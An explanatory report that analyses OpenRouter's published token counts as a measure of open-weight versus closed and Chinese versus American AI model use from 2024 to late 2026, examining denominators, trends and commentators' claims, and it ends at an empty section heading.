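# OpenRouter token shares as a measure of open-weight and closed AI model use

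## What OpenRouter counts and how a share is calculated

OpenRouter is a company that gives software developers access to several hundred AI language models through one interface. A developer sends a request naming a model, and OpenRouter forwards it to a business that runs that model. Such services are called routers. Because every request passes through its systems, OpenRouter can count how much text each model handles, and it publishes the totals. Analysts, investors and journalists convert those totals into shares, which they cite as evidence of which models people use.

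The totals are in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one.

Much of the interest in the shares concerns the division between open-weight and closed models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its owner's products and interfaces, or through partners the owner permits. A model can be open-weight without being open source. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of the sixteen notable open releases that analysts checked came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Open weights can also come with commercial conditions. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who logs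 model releases on his blog, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the condition that a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement first. Kimi K3 is still open-weight, since anyone can download it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a developer's program sends OpenRouter a piece of code to check and specifies Kimi K3 as the model. OpenRouter then picks a provider, a company with the hardware to run the model. It used to send most traffic to the cheapest provider, but now also weighs speed and reliability. An open-weight model can have many providers. Willison counted seven for Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. A closed model can be run only by its owner and the owner's permitted partners. The provider runs the model and returns the answer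 through OpenRouter, which logs the provider's token count and attributes the tokens to Kimi K3, regardless of which provider ran it.

The fullest description of that log is in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Each record holds the time, the model, the provider, the number of input and output tokens, some measures of speed, whether the user cancelled and whether the model called outside tools. The tokens a model produces while reasoning, before it answers, count as output. The researchers located users by the billing location of the account, which they considered more stable than IP addresses. They acknowledge that billing location can differ from where the models are used. For example, a firm with offices on three continents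 and one company account appears as a customer in one country.

These records don't include the text of prompts or responses. OpenRouter gets a rough idea of their subject matter from a random sample of about 0.25% of them. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that customers opt in to this sampling in return for a discount. Software sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google classification service, which returns a topic such as programming or role-playing games. The researchers saw only the topics. Claims about what the tokens were used for therefore rest on this small sample from customers who opted in, while claims about which model handled them rest on the whole log.

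### What enters the public totals

For its public rankings, OpenRouter adds up each model's input and output tokens for each day. According to its documentation for outside users of the data, *Data API*, the totals exclude private models, private endpoints, and all traffic under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which OpenRouter does not routinely store prompts or responses after processing them. Any share calculated from the public figures is therefore a share of public tokens only. For example, a hospital that requires zero data retention could send a lot of work through OpenRouter without any of it being counted in the rankings.

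OpenRouter counts a free token the same as one from the most expensive model on the list. It ranks the free version of a model separately from the paid version, which makes some of the free use visible. In mid-September 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) placed the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ninth, with 3.41 trillion tokens in a week. Because versions are ranked separately, a model whose users are spread over a free version, a paid version and a discounted batch version can miss the top of the table even if its combined total would place it there.

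Customers who bring their own key already hold an account with a provider such as Anthropic, and ask OpenRouter to route requests through that account instead of buying tokens from OpenRouter. OpenRouter's counting rules do not list this traffic among the exclusions, but they do not expressly include it either. Aubakirova and colleagues removed it from their charts of cost against usage, which would have been pointless if the log did not contain it. The public totals therefore probably include it, but this is an inference.

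Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same paragraph can produce more tokens with one than with another. OpenRouter uses each provider's count without adjusting it and warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. A model whose tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces gains a little share without processing any more text.

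OpenRouter also publishes shares based on requests and spending. The "Market Share" chart on its rankings page counts requests, and the ranking of models by task uses money spent. These measures can give very different results from token counts. According to a mid-November 2026 edition of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, Google's models took 13.6% of text requests in the week beginning 2 November, behind only DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. But no Google model was among the ten with the most tokens.

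### The formula and its denominators

The calculation is a single division:

token share of a group = tokens handled by the models in the group ÷ tokens handled by the models in a stated larger set

The trouble is in the words "stated larger set", because people who quote the figures often leave it unstated. There are four obvious candidates.

The broadest denominator for a share is all tokens in the data. Aubakirova and colleagues used it for their main comparison of open-weight and closed models, and found that open-weight models accounted for roughly a third of tokens by late 2025. They could use this denominator because they had the full log and could label every model in it.

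OpenRouter's data interface lists the fifty most-used models for each day by name and combines the tokens of all the others in a single row marked "other". Outsiders cannot tell how much of that row comes from open-weight models. One solution is to leave the row out and divide by the tokens of the named models only. The resulting open-weight share equals the share of all traffic only if the "other" row has the same mix of open-weight and closed models as the named ones.

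Shares are also often calculated from a much smaller set, the top nine or ten models, because the main chart on the rankings page names only that many and groups the rest as "Others". OpenRouter gave the cut-off as ten models in September 2026 and nine in November. The weekly vendor shares in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), for example, are shares of "top-9 token volume". This denominator inflates the shares of developers whose traffic is concentrated in one or two heavily used models. A developer with the same traffic spread over eight moderately used models can be left out, which is one way Google could rank third by requests and be missing from the token table.

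The last set contains only open-weight models. It suits questions about competition among them, and Aubakirova and colleagues used it to show that by late 2025 no single open model had more than 25% of open-weight tokens. Open-weight models had a third of all traffic, so a model with 25% of open-weight tokens would have had about 8% of the total, and treating the 25% as its market share would overstate that share threefold.

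### The week ended 22 November 2026

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in one week. That total excludes requests that developers sent directly to a model's maker and models they ran on their own machines. Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese and three were American.

| | Tokens (trillions) | Share of all tokens | Share of top nine |
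|---|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models | 111.16 | 53% | 85% |
| Three US models | 19.21 | 9% | 15% |
| All models outside the top nine | 79.63 | 38% | – |
| Total | 210.00 | 100% | – |

This table can be used to say that Chinese models have 53% of all tokens or 85% of the top nine's tokens, and the two figures suggest quite different markets. The 53% is safer, but it is a minimum, because some of the 79.63 trillion tokens outside the top nine surely went to other Chinese models. The Chinese share of all tokens could be anywhere from 53%, if none of them did, to 91%, if all did, and the top-nine figures don't narrow that range.

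Changes in which models are counted can also distort week-to-week comparisons. Yicai Global reported that the Chinese volume had fallen 6.7% from the week before, while the US volume had risen almost 30%. OpenRouter's rankings from about a week earlier had seven Chinese models and two US ones in the first nine places. The seven Chinese models add up to 119 trillion tokens, and a 6.7% fall from that gives almost exactly the later week's 111.16 trillion. The two US models add up to 14.7 trillion, and the later week's 19.21 trillion is about 30% more. It looks as though a US model replaced a Chinese one in the top nine, so the reported changes compare seven Chinese models with six, and two US models with three.

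The same confusion of denominators appears in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, where Gülen (2026) wrote in February that models built in China accounted for 61% of total token consumption. The 61% is their share of the tokens used by the top ten models, 5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion. Gülen also puts the whole platform at about 12.1 trillion tokens a week. If that total is for the same week, which is unclear from the article, the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of all tokens. As in November, this is a minimum for Chinese models overall, because it leaves out any that ranked below the top ten.

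That week's leading model, MiniMax M2.5, had almost tripled its tokens in seven days, to 2.45 trillion. Gülen attributes part of the rise to free promotions. The coding tool Kilo Code had offered the model free for a week from 12 February, and a rival, Cline, ran a similar promotion.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Chinese share and open-weight share overlap heavily but measure different things, though commentators often use the first as a stand-in for the second. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore labelled every model separately by whether its weights are public and by where its developer is based, grouping Taiwan and Hong Kong with China. Neither label depends on where the model runs or who pays for it, so a DeepSeek model running on a server in Virginia for a Californian start-up adds to the Chinese total. Such use seems to be common. OpenRouter's chief operating officer,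 Chris Clark, whom Gülen quotes, described Chinese open-weight models as "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms" (agentic flows are automated work of many steps).

Many open-weight models are not Chinese. Llama is American, Mistral's open models are French, and OpenAI has released the gpt-oss family with downloadable weights. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, open-weight models from outside China averaged 13.7% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025, compared with 13.0% for Chinese ones. Using the Chinese share to measure open-weight use would therefore have missed about half of it.

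Some Chinese models are closed, at least for a time. Willison records that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but later released those of Qwen 3.8 Max. More often, a developer sells access first and publishes the weights later. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was available only through an interface when it launched in August, and its weights followed. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. An analyst has to decide how to classify tokens used before the weights are released, when the model is closed by any strict definition but everyone expects it to open. Neither label fits the models that OpenRouter lists under the author name "Stealth", which their makers test anonymously. By OpenRouter's count, these models received 2.5% of text requests in the week beginning 2 November.

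The open-weight share for the week ended 22 November depends on whether particular models have open weights. Yicai Global named four of the six Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 (65 trillion tokens) and V4.1-Flash (15.4 trillion), Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash (12.2 trillion) and Tencent's Hy4 flash (10.2 trillion). It gave no information on their weights. Willison found downloadable weights for three closely related models from June to August 2026: DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Tencent's Hy4 Preview. The four November models are therefore likely to have open weights, but this is not certain, because a developer can change its policy from one release to the next, as Alibaba's wavering over Qwen shows.

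The four models together had 49% of all tokens that week, and V4.1-Flash-1017 alone had 31%, so mislabeling that one model would change the open-weight share by 31 percentage points. The three US models may not all be closed either. Yicai Global did not name them, and the free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, from an Nvidia family with downloadable weights, was in the top ten in September and, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, in early December.

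Analysts no longer have to do all of this labelling themselves, because OpenRouter now reports an open-model share of token volume through its data interface. Nathan Lambert (2026) uses that share in *How big is the open model economy today?*, a research note for his newsletter on open models. By early December, OpenRouter's rankings page also had a chart headed "Open / Closed". Anyone who quotes these figures relies on OpenRouter's decisions about which models count as open, including how it classifies models in the weeks before their weights are released.

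## How the open-weight share changed from 2024 to late 2026

Open-weight models handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than 70% by November 2026. The share climbed until the summer of 2025, fell back to roughly its starting level, and then more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

There is little evidence on the open-weight share in 2024, when OpenRouter was still small. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) starts its usage series in January 2025 because earlier volumes were low. Aubakirova and colleagues start theirs in November 2024.

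### The rise and fall of 2025

Chinese models supplied much of the growth behind the one-third open-weight share that Aubakirova and colleagues found for late 2025. Their share of all tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The researchers thought the open-weight share had settled at an "equilibrium" of roughly 30%, with closed models used for regulated and corporate work and open-weight models used where cost or customisation matters more.

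Demirer and colleagues, economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, gave a different account the same month. They collected token counts from OpenRouter's page for each model, so their shares are also out of nearly all tokens on OpenRouter. By their figures, the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then dropped to 25% by December, so it was hardly in equilibrium.

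The 45% figure conflicts with the introduction to the same paper, which puts the open-weight share "consistently below 30%". The higher figure is probably right, at least for the peak. In a week when Chinese models had nearly 30% of all tokens, adding the 13.7% that open-weight models from elsewhere averaged over the year gives a total of about 43%.

Venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) reported a steadier share, at 22–25% for most of the year with a brief spike to 35% in the middle. His peak is much lower than the one the economists found, but both accounts show the share back at about 25% by December.

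Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to closed models from Elon Musk's xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that became popular in late August. They found that its launch did not immediately take users from other models. Open-weight models may therefore have lost share without losing much traffic, because Grok's tokens increased the total.

### The reversal of 2026

Open-weight models began to recover in the first weeks of 2026. On 18 February, TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) reported that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, had switched to Moonshot's Kimi K2 for everyday bug fixes. That month, Chinese models took 61% of the top ten's tokens and overtook US models.

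Chinese models did not stay ahead at first. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), published in September, reported that they had led for 20 consecutive weeks, and by late November Yicai Global put the streak at 30. Both counts imply that the streak began in the week ending 3 May, so Chinese models cannot have been ahead in the last full week of April. Both counts also seem to cover only the most-used models. In the September week, Chinese models had 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens and US models had 21.8 trillion, which leaves 44 trillion in neither group.

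The open-weight share passed the closed share at about the same time. Dirac's *Token Market Share by Lab* (2026), a page that compiles OpenRouter's daily counts, covers the ten labs with the most tokens. Closed labs led by 60 to 40 in March, but open-weight labs led by the same margin by mid-June. Because Dirac sorts tokens by lab rather than by model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models presumably count as closed, and any closed Qwen model as open.

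At the start of June, Tunguz found a wider lead of 69.1% to 30.9%. He counted only tokens from models that could be named and labelled as open or closed. The difference between his 69% and Dirac's 60% two weeks later is probably due to what each counted, since nothing else suggests a sudden drop in June.

Open-weight models accounted for 71.7% of tokens on OpenRouter in the most recent platform-wide figure, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026). SnipVote's text is a pair of AI-written summaries of an announcement with the same title by Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026). The figure dates from 16 November, when that announcement introduced a partnership between OpenRouter and Hugging Face, the main site that distributes open-weight models.

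The 71.7% share is consistent with the counts for the week ended 22 November, when six Chinese models in the top nine had 53% of all tokens. If all six have open weights, a 71.7% share would also require about half of the tokens outside the top nine to come from open-weight models, which is plausible.

Little had changed by the week of 7 December, when Chinese models again had 85% of the tokens among the top nine models in OpenRouter's rankings. Adding Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra brings the open-weight share of the top nine to 88%, assuming that all the Chinese models have open weights. This figure is not comparable with the 71.7% because it covers only the top nine.

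| Period | Open-weight share | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 25% | all models with a usage page | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 45% | all models with a usage page | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | about 33% | all tokens in OpenRouter's log | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| November 2025 | 26.8% | tokens on OpenRouter | SnipVote |
| December 2025 | 25% | all models with a usage page | Demirer and colleagues |
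| March 2026 | 40% | top ten labs | Dirac |
| Early June 2026 | 69.1% | named models | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | top ten labs | Dirac |
| November 2026 | 71.7% | tokens on OpenRouter | SnipVote |

Figures from after 16 November may not be fully comparable with earlier ones. Hanouti and colleagues explain that Hugging Face used to route requests to language models through its own system and now sends them through OpenRouter. Hugging Face's service is meant for running the open-weight models that the company hosts. If OpenRouter includes this traffic in its public totals, the open-weight share will rise a little even if no developer changes models.

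### Growth in total traffic

Open-weight models' share of tokens can fall even as their use grows, because OpenRouter's total traffic has grown. Yicai Global reports 7.18 trillion tokens in the week ended 24 November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week ended 22 November 2026, about 29 times as much. Most of the increase came after February 2026, when traffic was still about 12 trillion tokens a week.

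Applying the open-weight shares of 26.8% and 71.7% to those two totals gives rough token counts for each group. Open-weight models went from about 1.9 trillion tokens a week to 151 trillion, a 78-fold increase. Closed models went from about 5.3 trillion to 59 trillion, an 11-fold increase, even as their share fell by 45 percentage points. The three US models in the top nine alone handled 19.21 trillion tokens in the November 2026 week, 2.7 times the entire platform's total a year before.

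These numbers cannot show how many customers switched from closed models to open-weight ones. The shares would be the same if no existing customer had switched and new customers, or new kinds of work, had gone mostly to open-weight models.

### Which model families gained

DeepSeek was the largest open-weight developer in 2025 and still is, but most of the other top developers have changed. The table compares the totals from Aubakirova and colleagues for November 2024 to November 2025 with OpenRouter's ranking for the week ending 7 December 2026. It includes only open-weight models, so it omits OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, which ranked sixth that week.

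| Developer | Tokens, Nov 2024–Nov 2025 (trillions) | Highest-ranked model, week to 7 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | 1st, with 77.8 trillion |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 | none in top ten |
| Meta (Llama) | 3.96 | none in top ten |
| Mistral | 2.92 | none in top ten |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | 1.65 | none in top ten |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | 8th, with 4.64 trillion |
| Z.ai | 1.18 | 3rd, with 12.6 trillion |
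| Moonshot (Kimi) | 0.92 | 7th, with 4.98 trillion |

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks developers' monthly shares of tokens from the ten most-used open-weight models on OpenRouter. Meta had 37.4% of those tokens in January 2025 and none a year later. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% at one point to 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2%.

Meta's figure of zero shows only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Lambert and Brand warn that such counts can miss traffic spread over many models.

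Chinese models' share of the top ten's tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, while the US share shrank. The rise cannot have been steady. DeepSeek alone had 75.6% in an earlier month, so the Chinese share must have fallen somewhat after that.

Because the platform has grown so much, absence from the top ten is now even weaker evidence of low use. The tenth model in the December week handled 3.72 trillion tokens. Mistral's models combined handled 2.92 trillion in the 13 months of the study, so a single Mistral model could exceed that total in one week and still not make the table. Mistral, gpt-oss and Qwen have all become less prominent, but the rankings do not show that their traffic has shrunk. A new Qwen model, Qwen4 35B A3B, handled 501 billion tokens in its first week.

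The lead among open-weight models changed repeatedly over this period. According to Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, the early leader, around the turn of 2026, and later launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. In late 2025 Aubakirova and colleagues described use as spreading across more models, with none above 25% of open-weight tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 exceeded that share in the week ended 22 November 2026, when it had 31% of all tokens. That would be about 43% of open-weight tokens if open-weight models had 71.7% of the total.

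The weekly figures are also volatile because so much traffic goes to one model. In the week to 7 December, V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 28% fewer tokens than the week before, a drop of about 30 trillion.

### Why the share rose

Jumps in the series often follow the release of new models. Aubakirova and colleagues matched the spikes of 2025 to launches such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Tunguz found that use surges after a cluster of launches and then levels off higher than before. In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed about a trillion tokens within a day of its release.

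Closed models also get a boost from launches. Grok Code Fast 1 did in 2025, and in the week of 7–13 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, Yicai Global recorded a 32% rise in token volume for US models, compared with 7.9% for Chinese models. Launches on both sides would push the open-weight share up and down, as they did in 2025, but they do not explain why it rose past 60% and stayed there.

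Low prices are the most common explanation. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) observed in April that the vendors gaining share all charged low prices, often below $1 per million tokens. A survey by the bank UBS, cited by Yicai Global, found that Chinese developers mostly earn gross margins of 20% to 40%, so they do not seem to be selling at a loss.

But open-weight models were already cheap when their share was falling. Demirer and colleagues calculated that they cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they had only a quarter of the tokens. Tunguz concluded from similar figures in December 2025 that closed providers had kept their pricing power.

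There is also no clear evidence that the price gap has widened since. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, with no measurable trend since 2023. The trend estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with both a gap that shrinks by about a fifth each year and one that almost doubles. The analysis also uses list prices and does not weight models by usage, so it could miss a price cut on the one or two models that account for most of the traffic.

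A more convincing explanation is that open-weight models became good enough for work that developers had previously given to closed ones. The most important example is programming, which grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Gülen's February article in Dataconomy. Programming is demanding work, and Demirer and colleagues found that developers used more capable models for it than for any other category. As long as closed models were clearly better at coding, programming's growth favoured them, which fits the fall in the open-weight share in late 2025.

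By February 2026 that advantage had narrowed. MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla found that on 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general capability index, at 60% of the price. Once a cheaper model can do the job, a lot of traffic can shift to it, even if the price difference is not new.

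Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai Global that companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models for their workflows had accelerated markedly from May to June. The open-weight share overtook the closed one in the same period. This timing suggests a link, but a direct test would require data on individual customers, which the published totals do not provide.

Coding agents make the shift look larger when measured in tokens. These programs carry out a task in many steps, and at each step they typically send the model the whole history of the task again. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up at 100,000 tokens, but the agent has sent the model 2.55 million in total. Providers keep the repeated part in a temporary store, called a cache, and charge much less for reading it again.

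Yicai Global reports that OpenRouter found about 90% of the volume of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a leading model, came from cache reads of these repeated tokens. Cache reads were priced at around 0.6 US cents per million tokens, about 80% below the price of similar models such as GLM-5.3-Flash. This low price gives developers a reason to run long, repetitive agent tasks on DeepSeek's models in particular, and each repetition adds to the open-weight share.

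## What commentators have argued from the figures

Commentators have used OpenRouter's figures to call for American investment in open-weight models, to claim that businesses overpay for closed ones, and to declare that China leads the world in AI use. The figures usually support narrower claims than those in the headlines.

### Lambert's case for American open models

Lambert and Brand wrote *The ATOM Report* to encourage investment in open language models. It grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for stronger American open models, and leaves policy recommendations to that project's own essay. Taken together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

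1. Researchers, start-ups and governments increasingly build on open-weight models.
2. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in use.
3. It matters which country's models people build on.
4. So the United States should invest more in open-weight models of its own.

OpenRouter's data is relevant only to the second premise, where it supports the report's main measure, Hugging Face downloads. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Lambert and Brand found a larger shift in the same direction on OpenRouter.

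Their OpenRouter series includes only open-weight models, so it cannot show whether those models are gaining on closed ones. A Chinese share of 72.7% is possible whether open-weight models handled nearly all of OpenRouter's tokens or hardly any. The Chinese lead in this series widened towards the end of 2025, while the open-weight share of all tokens was falling.

Lambert and Brand also write that all the usage data they found correlates strongly with downloads and has a "similar distribution". That holds when the data is grouped by country, but not when it is grouped by developer. Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total, yet DeepSeek led on OpenRouter. Meta's Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025, but its downloads rose from 324 million in September to 476 million in March. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2%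 of the top ten's tokens within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

The two measures differ because they count different activities. A download is any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. But a company that hosts a very large model may download it once and then use it to answer millions of user requests.

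Comparing models of similar size removes some of the conflict. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, which fits its lead on OpenRouter better. But Lambert and Brand also devised a measure that adjusts for size, and it points the other way:

relative adoption = a model's downloads by a given age ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

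OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 on this measure 180 days after release. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout, although DeepSeek's models had 31.1% of the top ten's tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. Lambert and Brand take the scores as a sign that some American models remain popular long after release. Readers would not have inferred this from OpenRouter's series.

The Chinese lead therefore comes from different developers on each measure. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have about 208 million downloads, fewer than Llama alone. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi supplied 58 of the 72.7 percentage points. This arguably strengthens the case for American investment, since Chinese developers lead in both the small models people download and the large ones they rent. It also makes either measure a poor check on the other.

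### Lambert's forecast for open and closed models

In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, an essay published in his newsletter, Interconnects, on 1 June 2026, Lambert says he expects closed models to keep a premium market because people who rely on coding agents get more done with the best model and will pay for it. Closed labs can also design the model, the software around it and the serving system together, while an open-weight model has to work on many companies' systems.

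Lambert expects open-weight models to spread through cheaper work. Several companies compete at each stage of running them, which pushes prices down. He also expects businesses to keep a model once they find one good enough for a task, because setting up another is expensive. He concludes that open-weight models' share of inference will rise steadily, both on the big cloud services and at newer companies such as Together, Fireworks and OpenRouter.

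None of this is based on OpenRouter data, and the essay mentions OpenRouter only in that list of companies. OpenRouter's figures fit the forecast of a rising share, which at the start of June was about 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify. The leading open-weight model on OpenRouter has changed repeatedly, which fits less well with the idea that businesses will keep the model they first install. But a business that has settled on one model has little need for a service that switches between hundreds, so OpenRouter's data may not include the customers Lambert has in mind.

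A rising token share would not show that open-weight models are becoming as capable as closed ones. According to Turing Post, which interviewed him, Lambert does not believe they will ever catch up, and values them mainly for driving research. He uses OpenRouter's open-model share in his research note on the size of the open model economy, which concerns how much people use these models.

### Nagle and Yue's case that buyers underuse open models

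In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter's data to study why people used open-weight models so little. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue between May and September 2025. Open-weight models cost 87% less per token that summer and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Nagle and Yue concluded that buyers were underusing open-weight models.

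In their data, the weekly open-weight share ranged from 15% to 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the 45% peak that Demirer and colleagues reported for August 2025, which comes from the same platform and period. That peak is therefore less certain, and the statement in their introduction that the share was "consistently below 30%" may be correct.

Nagle and Yue estimated that better choices would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025. They reached the figure in four steps:

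1. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark.
2. Where they found one, they moved all the closed model's tokens to it and recalculated the cost.
3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the candidates. Spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
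4. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market for model access, $35.1 billion in 2025.

In one example, commentators compare Alibaba's Qwen 235B with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 had far more use.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that price and benchmark scores cover what buyers care about. Nagle and Yue do not claim that they do. Buyers may also value reliability, legal recourse against an established supplier, or not having to rewrite prompts that work. Some may be unaware of the alternatives, or believe wrongly that using a Chinese model on an American server sends their data to China. Token counts cannot be used to determine whether buyers chose closed models mainly out of ignorance, which would make the $24.8 billion mostly waste, or for good reasons, which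 would make it roughly what they were willing to pay for those models' advantages.

In a regression that adjusted for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models had 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. They present this as a correlation, not as an effect of openness. The difference was not statistically significant in versions of the regression that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

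Some of the savings also have little to do with openness, because many buyers could have saved money by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge. The simulation keeps prices fixed, although moving that much work at once could strain the companies that run open-weight models. The last step extends the result from a platform with just under 1% of the market to the whole market, which Nagle and Yue call "a very strong assumption".

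The open-weight share has since more than tripled, from about 20% to about 72%. Buyers may have been slow to notice a bargain, or the models of 2025 may not have been good enough for the work while their successors were. The leading models of late 2026, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, are newer than the ones Nagle and Yue described as underused. This slightly favours the second explanation, though buyers who had only just noticed open-weight models would probably choose new ones too.

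### American companies and Chinese models

In July 2026, *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart with a short text from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Chinese models were processing a record share, about 58%, of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter. The share had tripled since mid-January and briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. In early 2025 it was below 10%, while American models had about 80%.

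Fortune (2026) repeated the figure in August and called OpenRouter the closest thing the AI industry has to a "Nielsen rating", after the company that measures American television audiences. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* rounded it up to 60%, and the investment platform Webull attributed it to a market newsletter, The Kobeissi Letter. The figure in all these reports comes from OpenRouter's counts, so they do not confirm one another.

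Fortune argued that American companies are choosing Chinese models "workload by workload" for their price and performance. The 58% figure supports this for work that passes through OpenRouter, but it is a share of tokens, not companies. If 95 companies each sent a billion tokens to American models, and five companies running large coding agents each sent 30 billion to Chinese ones, Chinese models would have 61% of the tokens and 5% of the companies.

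Spending records give a different impression. Six days later, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) used data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' AI spending. The article described "at least a minor shift" towards the alternatives but said that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' purchases.

Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users access Chinese models through hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter so that their data stays in the United States.

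Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* argues that American labs may struggle to justify their prices and the investment behind them, because Chinese open-weight models held OpenRouter's top five places and most corporate work does not need the smartest model. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries.

But a large share of tokens can account for a small share of spending. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025 ($1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones), closed models would take about 76% of spending with the 28% of tokens they had in November 2026. If open-weight models reached 95% of tokens, the closed share of spending would fall to about 30%. These figures are only illustrations, because prices have changed since 2025. Still, the threat Axios describes depends on prices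 at least as much as on rankings.

### From one platform to the world

Some reports present OpenRouter's traffic as global AI use. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens between 5 and 11 October. That was the total for OpenRouter alone, which Chu names as the source of the ranking.

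Chu also reported that Chinese models' tokens rose 51% in a week, to 86.74 trillion, and that American models' tokens rose 17%, to 18.97 trillion. Those percentages imply gains of about 29 trillion and 3 trillion, but the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. Models outside the two national totals must therefore have lost about 26 trillion. Some of those models were probably also Chinese, such as older versions that developers were replacing, so Chinese models as a whole may have grown much less than 51%.

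The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google's Gemini in global usage* (2026) made a stronger claim, also from OpenRouter's data. ChatGPT and Gemini are consumer products whose users deal directly with OpenAI and Google. Because OpenRouter's counts leave out consumer apps, as Yicai Global points out in its own report on the rankings, they cannot show that anything has overtaken ChatGPT.

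### Use in Washington

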